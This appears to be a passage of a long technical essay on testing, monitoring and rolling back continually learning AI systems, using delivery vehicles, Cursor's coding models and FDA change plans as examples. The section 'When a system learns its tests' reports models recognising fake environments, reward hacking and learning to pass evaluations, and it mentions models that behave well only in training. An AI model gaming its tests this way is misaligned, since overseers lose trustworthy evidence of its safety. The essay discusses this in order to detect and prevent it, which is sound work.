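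A fixed limit adds little delay at a stop sign. Always braking as if the road were wet adds about two-thirds of a second per stop compared with the 12-metre limit, and always braking as if it were icy adds four seconds. Adaptive limits are more useful for merging, where a vehicle that always waited for a gap that would be safe on ice might never join the motorway.

### What the checker can't prevent

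A checker can enforce a rule only if it can detect the conditions that the rule depends on. A school-zone speed limit, for example, may apply only at certain hours, so the checker needs to know the time. If the checker can't recognise a police officer's wave, it will hold the vehicle at the line and block the road. If it uses a learned model to recognise the gesture, that model becomes part of the safety mechanism, so the developer has to freeze and test it too.

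The checker also cannot catch perception errors that it shares with the learner. Suppose both use the same cameras, which miss one stop sign in 1,000. In a fleet that passes 200,000 stop signs a day, both components would miss 200 of them. A surveyed map could provide a second source. If it also missed one sign in 1,000, and its errors were unrelated to the cameras', the map and cameras would both miss a sign only about once every five days. But a temporary sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map and may also be muddy and hard to see, so the two could fail together more often than that.

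Sometimes there is no safe fallback. A road vehicle can usually stop, but stopping may be unsafe if a lorry is close behind. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in airspace known to be clear. When every action was unsafe, Shperberg and colleagues' shield chose one at random. It is better to deal with the most critical danger first, as Hobbs and colleagues describe for an aircraft about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. A rulebook can provide that ranking. The developer can also keep the vehicle away from places where it would have no fallback, for example by making it wait before a level crossing until there is room to stop on the other side.

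### How a learner comes to depend on its shield

The checker can hide how far the learner has drifted. Suppose that without the checker, the approved version would roll through one stop sign in 10,000, and after months of updates the learner would roll through 80% of them. With the checker, the vehicles still stop almost every time, so their driving records look nearly normal. But if the checker misses one sign in 1,000 for reasons that don't affect the learner, such as a gap in the checker's map, the fleet's violations rise from one every 50 days to 160 a day.

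Training with a shield can cause this kind of drift. When the shield replaces an action, the developer has to decide what reward to give the action the learner proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options and conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either. If the proposed action receives the reward that the safe replacement earned, the learner never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. If it receives a penalty, the learner has a reason to avoid unsafe actions but may still propose them after training.

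The developer should therefore log every intervention, including the situation, the proposed action, the executed action and the rule that caused the change. A rising intervention rate can reveal drift before anyone gets hurt. Training should credit the outcome to the executed action and mark the proposed one as rejected. Leaving these records out of training would repeat Cursor's mistake with invalid commands.

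If the learner copies the executed actions without that distinction, it could also pick up a bad habit, because the records would show a vehicle approaching at full speed and braking hard at the last possible moment. For interventions like these, the developer should train on a normal, gradual stop instead.

### Fixed checks for software agents

A software agent can have a similar checker. If an agent buys supplies, a payment service outside the model can approve a purchase of amount a only if

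s + a ≤ L

where s is the money already committed that day and L is the daily limit. The service should count money as committed when it approves a purchase, even if the payment goes through later. The vehicle's checker likewise has to count the distance travelled before the brakes respond.

Permissions work the same way. A coding agent might have access to one project and a fixed list of tools, and need a person's approval to delete anything. An instruction in its prompt or memory file is not a fixed check, because an update can change how the model responds to it. *GURU* applies the Simplex pattern to groups of agents by placing a rules engine between the learned agents and validated tools such as solvers.

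Refusing an action and asking a person is often a safe fallback for software, but not always. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave the data unusable, so the fallback has to restore the earlier state. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so the check has to happen before the agent sends it.

These checks have the same limits as the vehicle's. A payment service that required an open refund request would have blocked the unrequested refund in Shao and colleagues' experiment. If the customer had made a request, the service could have capped the amount but couldn't have determined whether the customer deserved the money.

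## Testing each update, watching it in use and withdrawing it

A shield blocks only the violations it can detect, and it can hide how much the learner behind it has changed, so the developer also has to test the learner itself after every update. An update gate runs these tests in order, starting with those that need the fewest resources, so that most bad candidates fail before a vehicle uses them on a road. The gate for the delivery vehicle could have seven steps.

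| Step | What the developer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers fleet records, filters out violations and notes which version produced each record | A sudden change in the share of violations, or a flood of records from one place |
| Train | Trains a candidate while the approved version stays in use | Drift from the approved version exceeds its cap |
| Fixed rule tests | Runs the same scenarios on every candidate, including all past failures | Any violation of a hard rule, or a vehicle that complies only because it hardly moves |
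| New and hidden scenarios | Runs scenarios that the training team has never seen | The candidate does clearly worse than on the fixed tests |
| Shadow run | Feeds live sensor data to the candidate, which proposes actions but controls nothing | The candidate proposes to roll through a sign |
| Limited release | Lets the candidate control a few supervised vehicles | More violations or checker interventions than in the rest of the fleet |
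| Widen or withdraw | Extends the release in stages, or restores the approved version | An indicator crosses a limit that the developer set beforehand |

The fixed tests reveal forgetting well because every version faces the same junctions. If the vehicle stops less reliably after its winter on the industrial estate, its score falls. The hidden scenarios show whether a candidate has learned the rule or only the test junctions.

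A shadow run tests the candidate on realistic input without risk, but the live version still controls the vehicle. If the candidate would brake half a second late, the live version brakes on time, and the next camera image shows the vehicle where it should be. The candidate never has to recover from its own mistakes, so a shadow run can't reveal errors that compound. The developer has to look for those in simulation and in the limited release.

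*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI systems, describes staged deployment as expanding a system's use in small steps, so that conditions never change sharply between evaluation and use. If 1% of the delivery fleet runs the candidate, those vehicles pass 2,000 stop signs a day. A candidate that rolls through one sign in 1,000 has an 86% chance of doing so at least once on the first day. For one that rolls through one in 10,000, the chance is 18%, so a first day without a failure is weak evidence against a fault that rare.

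*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple gate built for the US Navy, which wants vision software that can track what happens on aircraft carrier decks. Each network has a set of active weights that keeps learning and a reserved set that changes only when three conditions hold. First, the new weights must meet the safety and performance standards. Second, the current ones must fail those standards or, if the operator has chosen to maximise performance, do worse than the new ones. Third, a person must approve the change, unless the operator has switched that requirement off. A monitor reruns a fixed set of tests to catch forgetting, and it can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down.

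The team tested this design only on small images of rotated digits. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond the range it had started with when the digits' rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly. A gate can reject a bad update but can't produce a good one in time, so the developer also needs a safe way to stop or restrict the system.

### How many clean trials an update needs

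If a candidate breaks a rule with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials that a candidate with a rate of p would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. A developer needs about 30,000 such trials to show that a candidate rolls through fewer than one stop sign in 10,000. If the candidate commits one violation, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to show the same thing, and with two violations, about 63,000.

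These numbers limit the risk from a single update. A developer who tests a new candidate every day and accepts a 5% risk each time could easily approve several bad ones in a year. The simplest way to keep the chance of approving *any* bad update at 5% is to divide the 5% equally among the year's updates.

| Updates a year | Error allowance for each | Clean trials for each | Clean trials a year |
|---|---|---|---|
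| 1 | 5% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 55,000 | 660,000 |
| 365 | 0.014% | 89,000 | 32 million |
| 1,752 (every five hours) | 0.0029% | 105,000 | 183 million |

The number of trials per update grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the error allowance, but the yearly total grows much faster. A shadow run on a fleet that passes 200,000 signs a day could supply 89,000 trials in about eleven hours, though only for mistakes that it can reveal.

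A strict test also rejects good updates. A candidate that rolls through one stop sign in 100,000 breaks the rule a tenth as often as the developer allows. It has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a violation, but only a 41% chance of completing 89,000.

Independent trials are also hard to get. Suppose a simulator has 300 junctions and the developer runs each one 100 times. If the candidate either always stops or always rolls at a given junction, those 30,000 runs count as only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Varying the light, traffic and approach speed helps only if those details affect whether the vehicle stops. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all the trials, so a developer who wants the same assurance for badly lit junctions needs about 30,000 clean trials at those junctions.

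### Why road miles can't validate each update

The same calculation requires far more miles for deaths, because they are very rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

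Those miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Driving 275 million miles in a day would take about 458,000 vehicles running around the clock, and the next day's update would need another 275 million. Dividing the allowed chance of error among 365 updates raises the distance to about 816 million miles per update.

Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, which are far more common. Large fleets now drive that far. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes. A record like this is good evidence about how a company develops and releases its software, but it covers many software versions, so it can't show that the latest update is as safe as the one before. To show that, the developer needs events common enough to count, such as stops at stop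 signs, and evidence linking them to crashes.

### What the next version can inherit

Test results describe only the version tested. A developer can reuse old test scenarios but has to run them again after each update, unless an earlier guarantee still applies. A proof about a frozen checker remains valid if its assumptions still hold, and a certificate like SafeAdapt's covers every version whose weights stay within the certified region.

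Repeated use also makes a test less reliable. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model and checked each one on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer used each accept-or-reject decision to find changes that happened to score well on those 100 cases.

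With a 10% error allowance for each test, the process approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. The researchers measured quality by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

They recommend a test that returns only "approve" or "deny", since detailed scores help a developer fit the model to the test. When an update passes, they also reassign its share of the error allowance to later tests. This doesn't increase the risk of approving at least one bad update, because approving a good update is not an error, and if the update was bad, at least one has already been approved, so later errors can't add to this risk.

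Their most effective method also has the developer specify in advance exactly how the model will learn from new data. The test can then be less strict with updates that stay close to that plan. In a second simulation, in which most changes were improvements, splitting the allowance equally led to an average of two approved updates in up to 15 tests. The three methods with recycling led to averages between 4.5 and 5.5.

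At the extreme, the delivery vehicle's developer could use the full 5% for every update as long as all the earlier ones had passed. Each update would then need only 30,000 clean trials, because only the first bad update matters and it has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the first update to fail its test would use up the year's allowance. A candidate ten times better than required fails such a test 26% of the time, so the developer would probably use it up within a week.

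The version each update is compared with also matters. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied "bio-creep", a gradual decline that occurs when each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. In one simulation of diagnostic software, each update lowered either the share of sick people the software detected or the share of healthy people it cleared by 2.5 percentage points, and raised the other by 1.25 points. The measure that fell alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

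A policy that compared each candidate with the last approved version, allowing a loss of up to five points, let this decline continue. Policies that compared each candidate with every earlier approved version controlled the decline. Once the software has improved, a policy that compares candidates only with the original version can approve an update much worse than the current one. That policy did worst in a simulation where proposals alternately improved and declined, while comparison with the last approved version gave the best average performance.

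Sequential tests let a developer examine results as they arrive. Someone who checks an ordinary test every morning and stops as soon as the result looks good will approve too many bad updates, because each check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. In a group-sequential test, the developer plans the checks in advance and divides the allowed error rate among them. The developer can then approve a clearly good update early, and can always reject a bad one immediately. These tests still require fairly stable conditions. Feng, Emerson and Simon advise checking that the comparison between versions stays roughly the same over time, because otherwise last month's results may be a poor guide to next month's.

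### Algorithms that may return no update

A developer can also build the safety test into the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the solution it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is zero or negative when the behaviour is acceptable. For the stop sign, g could be the violation rate minus one in 10,000. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting an unacceptable solution.

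The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests going back to the existing solution in that case. It doesn't assume that the existing solution is acceptable, so the developer has to check that separately. It also points out that an algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the definition but be useless.

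The number of trials needed to show that violations are rare depends heavily on the choice of statistical bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues use, showing a rate below one in 10,000 with δ = 0.05 would take about 150 million trials without a violation, instead of 30,000.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm adjusted the formula for how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the safety test required that low blood sugar not become more common. A conventional algorithm that was penalised for low blood sugar still often proposed changes that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. The user had to recognise a bad outcome but did not need to know which settings would cause it.

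The guarantee limits the chance of accepting a bad update, not the chance of a violation at each stop sign. It applies to one run of the algorithm, so a developer who runs it every night has to divide δ among the runs to keep the total chance within δ. A developer who adjusts the training after "no solution found" and retests on the same data runs into the problem that Feng and colleagues studied.

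It also assumes that the test data resemble the conditions in use. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how much performance can suffer when they don't, using systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and only 75.3% of the system's answers were correct. Correcting exactly for the new mix of requests restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of the time.

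The researchers found it harder to handle cases where the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. A delivery vehicle would face this if a town changed its traffic law but not its signs. The camera images would not reveal the change, so the developer would need new labels from people. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

A newer method can accept part of an update instead of all or none of it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records from a safe version to estimate how an untested candidate would behave. If the candidate would take some action three times as often as the safe version did, each record of that action counts three times:

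E[loss under candidate] = E[(π_candidate / π_safe) × loss], averaged over the safe version's records

The method then limits how far the candidate's probabilities can exceed the safe version's. It uses the records to find the loosest limit that keeps the expected loss within the user's tolerance. During use, the system draws actions from the candidate and rejects some, so its behaviour falls between the two versions'. In a test on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work.

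This method limits an average, so it suits soft rules such as the one on harsh braking. It would be less useful for stop signs, because if the approved version rolls through one sign in 10,000, its records contain very few violations from which to estimate how often the candidate would do so. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the surroundings don't change.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's retraining of its coding models is the best public example of a fast update gate. Cursor tests Composer on suites that include its own benchmark, CursorBench, and has also compared versions on live users. Jackson and colleagues report that with Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

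The cycle is fast partly because of the training method. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the method needs examples from the version of the model it is about to improve. Once the weights change, the existing examples are from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new model to collect fresh data. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. A developer using this method therefore has a technical as well as a commercial reason to keep tests short.

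Cursor's reward for Tab shows how much depends on details. In the simplified version that the company published, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when it is less sure than that. Cursor wanted this behavior from Tab. Composer could similarly avoid a penalty by asking clarifying questions, but Cursor did not want it to stop editing. The share of responses that contain edits is a useful indicator because it is easy to measure and changes quickly when a model finds an easy way to avoid its task.

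The same cycle would not suit the delivery vehicle. Jackson and colleagues describe no shadow run or human approval before each release, but a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. In five hours, 1% of the delivery fleet would pass about 420 stop signs. Even with no violations, that would show only a violation rate below about 0.7%. On such a cycle, simulation could supply the 105,000 clean trials that each update needs, but not experience on real roads.

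Cursor expects that as its agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback every few hours or less often, but will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### When a system learns its tests

Hidden tests can leak into the training data unnoticed. If the developer stores test-drive logs with the fleet's ordinary records, the next candidate trains on them and, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns, may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. The developer should store test logs separately, search the training data for copies, and replace hidden scenarios regularly.

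A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says that during training the model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, and reports that creating such tasks on a large scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways the developer didn't intend.

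A driving network could learn to stop at simulated signs and roll through real ones without any intention to deceive. Simulated camera images differ slightly from real ones, so the network could learn to treat them differently if it trained on different examples of each.

The developer can compare test results with results in use to look for a gap between them. Suppose a candidate commits no violations in 89,000 trials, then rolls through 40 of the first 200,000 stop signs on the road. At that rate, the tests should have produced about 18 violations, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in ten million. The tests therefore don't represent real driving, but the comparison doesn't show whether the vehicle recognised that it was being tested or the tests left out something important. Tests built from recent road recordings are harder to distinguish from real use. For a text agent, the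 developer can send test requests through the same interface that customers use.

The Oxford initiative also suggests examining the model's internal workings. If researchers could identify the parts of a network that produce refusals, they could check after every update whether those parts were still intact, and perhaps find damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and the initiative says the tools for tracking these parts through training don't exist yet.

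### Watching the released version

Some problems will appear only after release, so the developer has to keep measuring, and in some industries the law requires it. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened. Leading indicators record warning signs such as near misses, hard braking and interventions by the checker, which are more common and so can reveal a change sooner.

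The European Commission presented evidence on two leading indicators to a United Nations working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of documents on vehicle regulation, the research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded ordinary people's driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Time-to-collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, had an AUC of 0.832. One possible reason for the difference is that two cars driving two metres apart at the same speed are in danger but have no time-to-collision, because the gap isn't closing.

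An AUC of 0.883 isn't enough to predict individual crashes. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes also flags roughly 20% of normal driving. With one crash per 10,000 trips, only about one flagged trip in 2,500 would involve a crash. The indicator is more useful for comparing versions. If the share of flagged trips rose from 20% to 22% over 20,000 trips, the increase would be about seven times what chance variation would typically produce. But the figures come from human drivers, and automated vehicles may crash in other ways.

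A drift alarm needs a threshold. Suppose the approved version rolls through one stop sign in 10,000, or 20 a day across the fleet. An alarm set at 34 violations a day would go off by chance about once a year. If the rate doubled, the alarm would have about an 85% chance of going off on the first day. If the rate rose by only 10%, the alarm would usually take months to go off. The developer should also track the running total. After 100 days, a 10% rise would produce 2,200 violations instead of 2,000, which is more than four standard deviations above normal.

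An alarm like this depends on detecting violations in use. Goodman and colleagues could not measure their system's accuracy on live data, which was unlabelled, so they used measures of the system's confidence instead. Confidence is a weak substitute when a vehicle has learned a bad habit, because it may be high even as the vehicle rolls through a stop sign. People should therefore also review a random sample of drives, including ones that raised no alarm.

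Logs help explain what the indicators show. The developer should record the checker's interventions, which version made each decision and the sensor data it used. For each update, the log should also list the records used in training. The Oxford initiative notes that without such a log, it may be hard to tell whether harm came from the original training, from learning in use or from both.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training a system throughout its use can also keep its error rate below a limit, because training corrects the system as conditions change. Updates must come often enough and reach every copy. The argument fails where even a few errors can cause great harm, because training corrects errors only after they happen. The delivery vehicle can safely learn from a bad estimate of parking time, but not from driving into a junction in front of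 a cyclist. Where errors are that dangerous, the developer would instead need assurance that the system will not suddenly change its behaviour, for example because it behaves well only while it is in training.

### What a rollback leaves behind

If an indicator crosses its limit, the developer can restore an earlier approved version. A rollback should be quick and, in most cases, automatic, while a person should approve any wider release. A vehicle shouldn't switch versions in the middle of a junction, and one parked in an underground garage may keep the bad version until it reconnects. The developer also has to choose a version saved before the system learned the bad lesson. On a five-hour cycle, a week contains more than 30 updates, so if the bad lesson entered early, most of the saved copies contain it.

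Restoring the earlier weights doesn't undo everything the bad version did. Suppose it rolls through 5% of stop signs for three days before the developer withdraws it. By then, the fleet would have recorded 30,000 of its own rolling stops. If the next training run treats those records as normal driving, the new version can learn the same habit. Other companies' vehicles may also have recorded the rolling stops.

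Memories cause a similar problem. If the withdrawn version wrote "drivers on this street do not stop" in a shared file, the restored version will read it on its next shift. Other agents may have copied the note into their own files, or a process that reorganises memories may have merged it into a summary without recording its source. Nobody has tested the restored weights with the newer memories, either.

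The developer can prepare for a rollback by labelling every record and memory with its source, the time and the version that produced it. After the rollback, they can set aside everything the bad version wrote and any summaries built from it. If the labels are incomplete, the safest choice is to restore the whole memory store from before the release, although this also discards the useful lessons learned since. The developer should then run the fixed rule tests on the complete restored system, including its memories, maps and checker settings.

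A rollback can't undo actions already taken outside the system, such as an agent sending an email or deleting a file that had no backup. The restored version also still has its old faults and lacks data on roads that have changed since it was trained. If it now fails the tests too, the developer has to restrict where the vehicles drive or take them off the road until a new candidate passes.

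## Getting approval for medical devices and aircraft systems that change

A developer who can test, monitor and withdraw updates may still need a regulator's permission to release them. Regulators approve a particular product with particular software for a stated use. When the product learns, its software no longer matches what was approved, even if the change makes the product safer.

A regulator can approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Or it can require that the system stay frozen in use and that every new version be approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers advance approval for medical devices, while aviation authorities have so far built their methods around frozen systems.

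### The FDA's change plan

A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In principles issued jointly with the Canadian and British regulators, the FDA acknowledges that such requirements may not match the pace of machine learning. Approval takes more than a year for some AI devices, so a manufacturer that retrained every month could finish a dozen versions before the FDA decided on the first.

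A change plan, approved in advance, describes which changes a developer may make and how each will be tested. The FDA calls it a predetermined change control plan and first proposed it for AI devices in 2019. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

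The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 edition. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that most changes to the plan itself will need a new submission, so a developer can't let the learning process change the limits set in the plan.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it can't resolve its concerns about the plan, it may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The manufacturer can then sell the device but has no advance permission to change it.

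One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The table shows how the three parts of a plan might apply, with numbers added for illustration.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | Example for the patient monitor |
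|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Each change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic or differs between sites | Retrain twice a year to reduce false alarms, and release the same version to every hospital |
| Modification protocol | How to collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks set in advance | Significantly fewer false alarms than the original, with sensitivity at most three percentage points lower |
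| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | A quieter monitor could miss more emergencies in patients who were rare in the training data |

The FDA recommends that manufacturers propose a limited number of specific modifications that they can test. A proposal to "improve the model as new data arrive" would be too vague, because nobody could say in advance what evidence would be enough.

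The protocol has to keep test data away from the people developing the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. It must also state that if an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it will record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use more than once.

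### One change inside the plan and two outside it

Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies. Under the plan in the table, the manufacturer has to show that a retrained version detects at least 87%. It tests the new version on 1,000 recorded emergencies, and the monitor detects 895. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about

0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.879

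The lower limit is above 0.87, so the new version passes the sensitivity test. If it also produces significantly fewer false alarms, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again, but must still document the change and update the device's labelling. With only 200 recorded emergencies and the same detection rate, the lower limit would be 0.859, and the update would fail.

In the FDA's example of a change outside the plan, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The retrained model is as good as the old one at everything the plan covers. But the plan doesn't include a test of predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can market the monitor for prediction.

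A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but can't use the planned reference standard, the method for determining the correct answer. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the plan allowed the retraining.

The choice of reference standard matters for a system that learns from observation. Suppose the monitor's plan requires three doctors to review each recording and decide whether the patient was unstable. The manufacturer later has the software learn from nurses' reactions instead, because they provide far more data. If a nurse silences an alarm within ten seconds and gives no treatment, the software records a false alarm. But some nurses silence alarms without checking the patient, although hospital rules require them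 to check. This update is outside the plan because it changes the reference standard, even though the plan lists fewer false alarms as a goal.

Testing the monitor against the same labels would hide the damage. Suppose that nurses wrongly dismiss 50 of 1,000 real emergencies. A monitor that learned to ignore exactly those 50 would score 950 out of 950 against the nurses' labels, but its true sensitivity would be 95%. The doctors' review would reveal the 50 missed emergencies.

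The FDA's other examples show how narrow the permission can be.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Works on two more smartphones with cameras that meet the plan's specifications | Uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detects more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for a collapsed lung |
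| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | Detects abnormalities more accurately | Claims better performance in a particular group of children |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Processes images 20% faster without falling below the accuracy limits | Works with a different dose of the imaging drug |

The FDA had already authorised the ultrasound assistant for children, so the manufacturer wasn't extending it to a new group of patients. The manufacturer still needed to file a new submission because the plan didn't mention the claim.

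Every change in a plan must stay within the device's intended use, which is its general purpose. Plans should usually also keep the same "indications for use", which are the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA says it would find most changes to these indications difficult to assess in advance.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms that mean the manufacturer can't lawfully sell it. The FDA can seek a court order or have the devices seized. A manufacturer that decides not to make a planned change hasn't broken the plan.

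### Keeping the original version as a reference

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparison with the original guards against bio-creep by keeping the monitor's sensitivity at 87% or above, however many updates there are.

Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires them to compare theirs with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes were made under the plan. They can use a later version only if the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. Otherwise, a company could get clearance by matching another company's untested changes.

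The FDA also asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they will test separately and how they will detect changes in those groups' results after release, because an average can hide harm to a small group, such as patients with a rare heart condition.

### Automatic updates and different versions for different hospitals

The guidance covers devices that update themselves, which the FDA calls "continuous learning", and devices that a manufacturer updates by hand. The 2025 edition still includes both, according to the consultancy StarFish Medical. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it says they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. For the patient monitor, a plan might let the software adjust its alarm threshold within a fixed range if it passes an automatic test before each adjustment takes effect.

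In all six of the FDA's worked examples, however, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes. None shows what evidence would persuade the FDA to let a device retrain itself and release the result with nobody checking it. A developer can apply to do this, but has no published example to follow.

A change plan may only let the manufacturer release new versions of a device without a new submission, so having one doesn't mean that the device learns on its own. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) covers the clearance of GE HealthCare software that outlines anatomy for cancer treatment, and "self-updating" in its title suggests automatic learning.

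The FDA accepted change plans before Congress passed section 515C. An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the manufacturer had used a change plan to cover future modifications, according to the FDA's 2021 action plan for AI devices. The FDA now recommends that public documents summarise a plan's modifications, tests and performance requirements. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, so a hospital may know what kinds of change to expect but not the exact limits.

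A plan can also allow different versions at different sites. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and releases that version only at hospitals where it applies. The plan has to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling has to describe the version each site uses.

Local versions are harder to test because each site has fewer patients. If a hospital has 25 suitable test cases and the software makes no dangerous recommendations in them, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. Data from other hospitals can help only if their patients are similar, but the manufacturer made a local version because the patients differ. The manufacturer may have to limit local changes to a few settings, such as an alarm threshold, and keep the rest of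 the model the same everywhere.

After release, the manufacturer has to monitor each version. The FDA asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for restoring an earlier version, and whether it will run old patient data through an updated model and tell patients about important differences. Makers of delivery vehicles don't face this second question, but a patient whose cancer the old version missed may still be able to get treatment if the new version finds it.

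Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document sets out the main elements of a manufacturer's plan and principles for regulators that want to write their own rules.

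The FDA has not settled how to regulate learning in devices built on generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper requesting comments on the risks of such devices, testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten reports that the paper raises continuous learning in deployed devices and changes in a foundation model that the device maker uses but may not control. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. For now, a manufacturer can't rely on it as a route to approval.

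### Why aviation depends on fixed software

Aircraft engineers begin by listing what each function does, how it could fail and how serious each failure would be. The worse the failure, the less likely it must be and the stricter the development process. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) analyzes a landing system as an example.

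| Failure | Severity | Assurance level | Highest permitted probability per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reports the wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion |
| The system reports the wrong latitude | Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
| The system doesn't detect the runway | Major | C | 1 in 10,000 |

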